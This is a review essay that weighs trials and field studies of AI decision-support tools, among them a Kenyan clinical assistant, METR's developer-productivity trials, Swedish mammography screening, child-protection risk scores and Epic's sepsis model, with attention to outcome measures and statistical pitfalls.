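Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The assistant used GPT-4o to check officers' notes as they typed. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. Officers could open its suggestions,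 copy parts of them into their notes or ignore them. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the assistant and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

An officer interviewed for Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described a visit after the trial in which the assistant helped her find a heart defect. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect.

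The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had the assistant.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, where a value above 1 means higher odds of failure with the assistant. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so adjustment changed the assistant's apparent effect from slightly harmful to somewhat helpful.

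The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and clinics averaged only six or seven officers, so the split of patients within a clinic could be very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the assistant's group will include more failures even if the assistant helps. Here is an invented example with two clinics.

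| | Failures with the assistant | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic 2 | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

Patients do better with the assistant at each clinic, but worse with it when the clinics are combined. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model corrects for this by allowing each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. Michigan Public reports it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients in the assistant's group had a treatment failure.

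The researchers' estimates of the effect at each clinic favoured the assistant in 14 of 16 cases, but their method pulls each estimate towards the overall average, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval just about rules out a benefit that large. A smaller benefit is still possible, but detecting it would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

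The assistant did improve the officers' notes. Physicians rated 2,000 consultations. With the assistant, the odds of a better rating were 71% higher for the treatment plan and 74% higher for the diagnosis. But officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. More direct measures of care did not clearly improve. Among patients with a high fever, 42% got the right antibiotic decision with the assistant and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

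### What officers did after a red alert

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (91.8%), neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. These figures don't measure the assistant's overall accuracy, because they leave out any problems it failed to flag.

Officers followed the advice fully after 195 alerts (19.5%), partly after 573 and not at all after 232. The physicians then judged whether each response was justified.

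| What the officer did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

Most of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed the advice only partly. The officers also don't seem to have been good at picking out the bad alerts. About 8% of alerts were neutral or worse, so officers who rejected alerts at random would have been right about 8% of the time. The physicians considered 18 of the 232 rejections justified, which is also about 8%.

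However, the physicians were not in the room. An officer might have known that the patient couldn't afford a test, or noticed something without recording it. A physician who agrees with an alert will also tend to disapprove of anyone who ignores it, so the physicians' judgements of the advice and of the response are not independent.

Good advice can improve decisions without visibly changing outcomes. In an invented example, 1,000 patients trigger 100 red alerts, of which 92 are sound, and officers fully follow a fifth of the sound ones. About 18 patients then get the recommended care. If one in ten of them would otherwise have had a treatment failure, the advice prevents about two failures, and the total among all 1,000 patients falls from 20 to 18. A trial designed to detect a fall from 20 to 10 would probably miss this.

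Many primary care patients also get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits, such as those of finding a heart defect early. And Penda already audited its officers' work, which left less room for improvement than at many other clinics. (OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, but the main result flatters neither company.)

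### Developers who thought they were faster

It can take years to find out whether a medical decision was good. Software tasks finish sooner, so researchers can measure directly whether AI saves time after counting the time people spend reading, checking and correcting its output. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR measured this with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

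The developers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as fixing a reported bug. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any changes they made after another developer reviewed the code.

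Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Before the trial, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The experts had some reason for optimism, because models were doing well on programming benchmarks and two earlier experiments had found that AI made developers 21% and 56% faster. But those experiments used artificial tasks. In the one with the larger gain, developers wrote a very simple web server that had to pass tests they could see. A model's training data probably includes many such programs. The developers in METR's trial were changing projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and their work had to satisfy reviewers. METR's later study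 of maintainers found that reviewers often reject code that passes its tests.

Other researchers had found that AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51% in everyday work, but they measured output by counts such as lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise these counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, which largely avoids this problem.

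Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this kind of project. They don't claim that AI slowed most developers. The developers in the trial knew their projects very well and still had to spend time prompting the AI and checking its work, so the result fits the theory that experts gain least from advice on what they know best.

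The result is also out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
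| From August 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR thinks the estimates probably understate how much time AI saves. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

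Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If she keeps those four out of the trial, it will show that AI saves her no time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

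METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Asking developers wouldn't settle the question, because in the first trial they were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

### Breast screening, where AI also routed the cases

AI did better in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, then helped them look for cancers.

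The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 without AI, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's aim was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. The upper limit of the interval is 18% worse, so the trial met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

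Sensitivity, the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

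By the same calculation, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared, so the higher sensitivity doesn't mean that AI prevented many interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers that doctors could treat earlier, and others may never have caused harm. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), but the researchers present this difference as a description rather than a tested result.

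MASAI is strong evidence for this way of organising screening, but weaker evidence for AI advice. When the system sends a mammogram to one radiologist instead of two, the benefit doesn't depend on an expert following its advice. How well a model ranks cases on held-out data should therefore be a better guide to its usefulness for routing than for advice. The trial tested routing and advice together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The X-ray study in the previous section favoured dividing cases between the model and radiologists over showing radiologists the model's predictions.

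### A risk score that improved decisions without being followed

Child-protection agencies can't visit every family reported to them. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and they choose about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a risk score would help these teams choose better.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. The model had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for the X-ray model that gave radiologists no benefit on average. It mainly used the family's history with the agency and didn't use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the information it used, so the score seemed likely to add little to what they could find out themselves.

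For 17 months, Grimon and Mills randomised households so that teams could see the scores for some families but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children. The researchers measured harm with an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit often linked to abuse or neglect. The model's developers did not have access to these hospital records.

An index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046), and hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower (p = 0.068). The index result is only just statistically significant, and none of the index's six parts is significant separately, although all six differences are in the same direction. There was no clear change in how often people reported the children again. When a technical fault hid the score from a team that should have seen it, the children's outcomes were similar to those in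 the control group, which supports the main finding.

Workers looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions. They got better at choosing among children with similar scores, but they didn't investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, although the difference was only marginally significant. No investigator visited these children, so the difference suggests that teams had become better at recognising families who didn't need a visit. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

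One possible explanation comes from the teams' notes, in which workers with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a concern was new or old. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant in light of it. The benefit came mostly in difficult cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the researchers can't rule out that seeing any score simply reminded workers to think about the family's history.

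An experiment that measured only how far decisions moved towards the model's prediction would have missed this benefit. Uptake and over-reliance apply to advice that gives the expert an answer to accept or reject, so they don't capture advice that helps her by changing what she pays attention to.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, which the law doesn't allow. Their assumptions favoured the score. Workers who had the score still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that people and model together would outperform the model alone is therefore stronger than this evidence supports.

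Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where workers responded to a risk score in a more obvious way. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though this may be partly because children who have left home are less likely to be reported again. Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities.

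### What earlier tests had led people to expect

The table compares four of the trials.

| Trial | Compared with | Main outcome | Earlier evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinics | Officers without the assistant | Treatment failure within 14 days | Language models matched or beat clinicians on some written cases | No clear change |
| METR, early 2025 | The same developers without AI | Time per task | High benchmark scores, and gains of 21% and 56% on artificial tasks | 19% slower |
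| MASAI | Two radiologists for every mammogram | Interval cancers | More cancers found with less reading | Not worse, with more cancers found at screening |
| Colorado | The same teams without the score | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment | AUC of 0.76 for removal from home | Slightly less harm |

Earlier evidence was a reasonable guide to the result in MASAI, where the system did part of the work without anyone having to accept its advice. For METR's first trial, earlier evidence suggested the opposite of the actual result. The Colorado model had a modest AUC and used information that workers already had, yet it seems to have reduced harm.

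These results don't show that less accurate models give better advice, because the trials had different tasks and outcomes. They also don't test the weak form of the claim, because each trial compared AI with no AI rather than a more accurate model with a less accurate one.

The conclusions depended heavily on which outcome the researchers measured. The Kenyan researchers would have reported a clear success if they had rated only the officers' notes, while Grimon and Mills would have found no clear benefit if they had counted only new reports to the agency.

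Whether equal results count as a benefit also depends on the comparison. In MASAI, doing no worse than two radiologists was a gain because the AI saved radiologists time. In Kenya, the assistant was added to normal care, so equal outcomes would mean that patients had gained nothing measurable from it.

In the Kenyan trial, a more accurate model could have improved the 8% of red alerts that the physicians didn't consider sound, and caught problems that GPT-4o missed. But the officers did not fully follow the advice for four out of five red alerts, and most of that advice was already good.

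## Field studies of deployed advice systems

Officers in the Kenyan trial fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, and the reasons weren't clear from the counts alone. Researchers can often find such reasons by watching professionals at work. Other researchers use records to check a deployed system's past predictions or to compare workplaces with and without it. Field studies cover ordinary users and cases, but they usually don't randomize who gets the advice, so they are better for learning why advice fails than for measuring how much it helps.

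### Three tools in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study at a large American teaching hospital that documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Radiologists in three departments used AI tools to look for lung cancer and breast cancer, and to estimate bone age, which shows whether a child's skeleton is developing normally. In published results, the two cancer tools detected cancer about as well as radiologists, and the bone-age tool agreed with radiologists' verdicts of normal or abnormal in over 95% of test cases. None of the tools gave reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the tool's result, which differed from their opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw.

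Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses. When the tool marked a spot they hadn't reported, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, looked at older scans and scrolled through neighbouring slices to see whether the spot was part of a blood vessel. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. These radiologists worried about overlooking a small growth among hundreds of similar white spots, and the tool helped them avoid this.

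The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The tool often marked things they had already noticed and judged harmless, such as scars or old calcium deposits. They found it harder to decide whether a spot was cancer than to find it, and a mark on the image didn't help them decide. Most gave the marks a quick look and moved on. They also didn't feel able to drop a concern just because the tool had left a spot unmarked. In one such case, a radiologist asked for more images and a colleague then judged the spot benign. Trusting the tool might have spared that patient a visit, but no one had the long-term follow-up to be sure.

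The radiologists who assessed bone age had little to check the tool's answers against. They compared one X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures at one-year intervals, while the tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". When one radiologist thought a boy's bone age was 8 or 9 and the tool's answer was close to 10, she looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, learned nothing new and kept her answer. Software that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind each answer existed for this model, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

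Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that experts are more likely to investigate advice if it reduces their uncertainty, if they have time, and if they have other evidence to examine. The departments differed in all these ways at once, so the study can't show which matters most. It also can't show that the lung radiologists became more accurate, because the researchers didn't have the patients' outcomes.

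The tools gave an opinion on every case, whereas these doctors usually consulted a colleague only when unsure. Wolczynski and colleagues propose training an adviser to withhold advice when the likely benefit doesn't justify the time an expert would spend resolving a disagreement with it. Such an adviser might give the breast radiologists far fewer marks to dismiss, even if it were no more accurate on held-out images.

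### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. A specialist's report can take up to ten weeks. Google's model detected signs of the disease with over 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

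Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used the model at 11 Thai clinics. The developers had designed it to reject poor photographs, which it might misread. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. At first, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean another trip and another day off work. Nurses resented this when they could see no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking photographs. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one clinic screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

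Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model rejects the photographs of a fifth of both the ill and the healthy. Among the other 800 patients, it detects 90% of the ill and clears 95% of the healthy, so it refers 72 ill patients and 36 healthy ones. Referring everyone whose photograph was rejected adds 200 referrals, almost twice the 108 from readable photographs. An accuracy figure that covers only readable photographs would therefore leave out most of the specialists' extra work.

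The researchers fixed part of this problem without changing the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that they revised the rules so that specialists looked at rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. She also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately, so patients got referrals sooner.

The model itself remained accurate in live use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The model was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. It detected 91.4% of cases, while the specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8%. The held-out score had predicted the model's accuracy well, but it couldn't predict the trouble with light, internet connections and travel. The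 study had no comparison group screened the old way, so it doesn't show how many people kept their sight because of the model.

### A sepsis warning that often came too late

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

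| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Alert, and patient had sepsis | 843 |
| Alert, sepsis, and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and clinicians would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one who had sepsis. In 660 of the 843 cases it detected, the patient got timely antibiotics anyway, so clinicians would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late.

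Epic and the Michigan researchers labelled sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's first response, such as an order for antibiotics. A model trained on those labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and it can't learn about the cases they miss. Singh says Epic's definition of sepsis isn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he doesn't think its analysis was wrong.

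In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much the model's measured accuracy depended on what clinicians had already done. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which predictions they counted when measuring accuracy.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
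|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first related test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Without help from clinicians' earlier actions, it ranked patients no better than chance. This result comes closest to measuring what the model could add to a doctor's knowledge. It may slightly understate the model's value, since the model has less data early in a stay and a doctor who orders a blood culture doesn't necessarily suspect sepsis.

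### What happened to the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The second version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the first had 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics or related tests, so it seems to add much more to what clinicians already know than the first version did in Michigan.

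The sepsis model still raises many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The right setting ranged from a score of 14 to a score of 37 out of 100 across health systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overload its staff with alerts. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the developer considers the scores unreliable at that stage. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model gave an early warning in only about 42% of all cases.

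The accuracy figures may also be too high because the hospitals were already using the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. A false alarm could therefore lead to care that helped the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

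The study didn't measure patient outcomes, but a small randomised trial of the first version did. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients in 2019 at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. For one group, a warning from Epic's model appeared in the patient's record and a pharmacist got a message (the model is identified in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*). Patients in this group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and had more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5).

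The model that did badly in Michigan was part of a system that seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. Emergency departments may be an easier setting, because sepsis that begins outside hospital is usually easier to predict. The pharmacist may also have mattered more than the prediction. If a doctor already suspects sepsis, she learns nothing new from a warning, but a pharmacist who gets the same warning can prepare the drug sooner. The trial compared the whole system with normal care, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the prediction and how much from the pharmacist. It also ended early, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, and trials that stop early because of good results tend to exaggerate the benefit.

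In the same interview, Epic's director of nursing says customers reported a 20.6% fall in sepsis deaths. A figure like that can be misleading without a comparison group. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 1,000 sepsis patients a year, of whom 150 die. After it installs a warning system, doctors test more people and diagnose an additional 250 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 15% to 12%, a drop of a fifth, although the same number of people die.

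### Computer-aided mammography

Breast screening had a similar history before deep learning. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* traces AI for breast cancer detection back to the computer-aided detection systems of the 1990s and 2000s, which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Early tests were promising. In 2000, Warren Burhenne and colleagues reported that the software had marked 77% of a set of cancers that radiologists had missed but could have caught. The following year, Freer and Ulissey reported that radiologists reading 12,860 mammograms found 41 cancers without the software's marks and 49 after they also looked at the marks.

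American regulators approved the software in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Large observational studies of computer-aided detection software for mammography found no gain in accuracy. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared 43 American screening centres, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found that radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with the software and without it.

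Centres that bought the software may have had different patients or staff from those that didn't, so differences in their results may not have been due to the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with the software and some without. These radiologists detected 83% of cancers with it and 90% without it. This comparison removes differences between radiologists, but the women whose mammograms were read with the software may still have differed from the others.

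The early tests showed that the software could mark missed cancers, but they showed much less about how radiologists would treat the marks in routine work. Suppose that five of 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist would miss one of the five, and the software makes two marks per woman. The radiologist then has 2,000 marks to look at, and perhaps one or two of them point to the cancer that would have been missed. A radiologist who learns to dismiss marks quickly may well dismiss those too. The radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study also knew they would get a second look, so they may have been less careful the first time, as the doctors in the nephrology trial may have been.

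The later AI system in the Swedish MASAI trial did better, but it also decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

Experts can sometimes tell when a model is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so the workers saw wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with the workers' decisions.

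The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the model, so they weren't simply ignoring it. The fault that caused the wrong scores provided a useful comparison because no one had chosen which families would get them based on how the workers would react.

This result is encouraging, but the workers could check the score against the family's records and the caller's account, and many experts lack comparable information. Those checks could reveal a score based on wrong inputs. A correctly calculated score that was wrong because the family was unusual would be harder to notice. The study also measured departures from the score, not what happened to the children, so it can't show how often an override was the right decision.

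### Usage logs and language models

Companies that deploy language models can record every time a user opens, copies or accepts a suggestion, but these records are easy to misread as evidence of benefit. Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists open an AI tool's results in all three departments they studied. Judged by clicks alone, the tools would have looked successful in all three, but only one department regularly used the results.

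Acceptance rates have a similar problem, because an expert may accept advice to do what she would have done anyway. The sepsis model was right about 660 patients who got timely treatment regardless. In the RealHumanEval experiment, acceptance rates were also a poor indicator of how much time a model saved.

Comparing cases where people used a tool with cases where they didn't can also mislead. Suppose a doctor sees 200 hard cases and 800 easy ones. She gets 60% of the hard cases right alone and 70% with a language model, and 95% of the easy ones right either way. If she uses the model for 160 hard cases and 40 easy ones, she gets 75% of the cases right with the model and about 93% right without it, even though the model improves her accuracy on hard cases and doesn't lower it on easy ones.

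| | Hard cases right | Easy cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the model | 112 of 160 | 38 of 40 | 75% |
| Without the model | 24 of 40 | 722 of 760 | 93% |

The model looks harmful because she uses it when she is struggling. In other workplaces the bias could make the model look better than it is, for example if the most capable doctors adopt it first.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of the assistant in the Kenyan clinics, avoided the worst of these problems by comparing clinicians who had access to it with others who didn't. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the assistant said it had improved their care. The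 later randomised trial also found better notes, but no clear change in how often treatment failed. Korom and colleagues say the benefit depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the assistant, so a clinic that installed the same software without that encouragement could benefit less.

Researchers have also begun to study conversational systems in clinics. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) describe work with a Boston hospital on AMIE, Google's conversational AI system for clinical reasoning. A feasibility study can show whether patients and staff can use such a system safely, but not whether it improves decisions.

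### When experts lose practice

Advice may also change how well experts work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced the system and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

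The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced, but the study compared two periods, not two randomised groups, so the doctors' workload or the mix of patients could also have changed. The study also tested a system that points things out in images, and a language model that sets out a whole diagnosis could affect skill quite differently.

If this loss of unaided skill is real, it also distorts the usual measure of a system's usefulness. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have the system and in 30% when they use it, a gain of two percentage points. If their unaided rate then falls to 22%, a new comparison of examinations with and without the system will show a gain of eight points, even though the rate with the system is still 30%. A hospital can guard against this mistake by measuring its experts' unaided accuracy before it installs the system and using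 that figure in later comparisons.

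## What evidence to gather before deployment

Before installing a system, a hospital has to measure its doctors' unaided accuracy and gather most of the evidence about whether to install it. Some tests take a few days of an analyst's time and put no patient at risk, while others take years. It makes sense to run the quick, safe tests first and drop a weak system before anyone relies on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart drugs, proposes six stages, from tests on past records to monitoring after installation. The table follows a similar order but adds a blinded expert review and a controlled experiment, because both can expose bad advice before it reaches a patient.

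| Test | Question | Stop if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test on local cases | Does the output add to what our experts know? | The model is wrong in nearly all the cases that experts miss | Days of analysis, plus experts' time to answer the cases |
| Blinded expert review | Is the advice sound and specific? | It is dangerous more often than colleagues' advice | Tens of hours of experts' time |
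| Silent trial | Does the model work on live data, and in time? | Accuracy collapses and no one can fix it, or right answers come after staff have acted | Engineering work, and months of waiting for outcomes |
| Controlled experiment | Do the intended users decide better with the advice? | The gain is too small to justify the reading time | A few hours from each of several dozen users |
| Supervised live study | Do people use it safely at work? | The advice contributes to serious harm, or staff ignore it | Weeks of close supervision |
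| Randomised or staggered rollout | Do decisions or outcomes improve? | Outcomes get worse, or the results rule out a worthwhile benefit | Thousands of cases, over months or years |
| Monitoring | Does it still help? | Accuracy or use falls below a limit set in advance | Permanent staff time |

Before the team sees any results, it should write down what would make it cancel the project, since canceling is hard after a year's work.

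### Tests in which no one acts on the advice

The held-out test should use recent, consecutive cases from the place that will use the model, and local experts should answer the same cases without help. The team can then calculate how many of the experts' errors the model could correct with only as many suggestions as the screen will show. If the advice would trigger a treatment, the team should also calculate net benefit. The expert review still takes little time, since three experts who spend five minutes on each of 200 pieces of advice need 50 hours in total.

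In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. The model being tested used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on a held-out fifth of the original data. On 523 kidneys from the silent trial, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

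The team first suspected that the model did worse because the new patients were younger than those in the original data. Giving the model each child's age and which side the kidney was on barely helped. The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 on another 711 kidneys. A random split of the old records could not have revealed this fault, because those images were all JPEGs.

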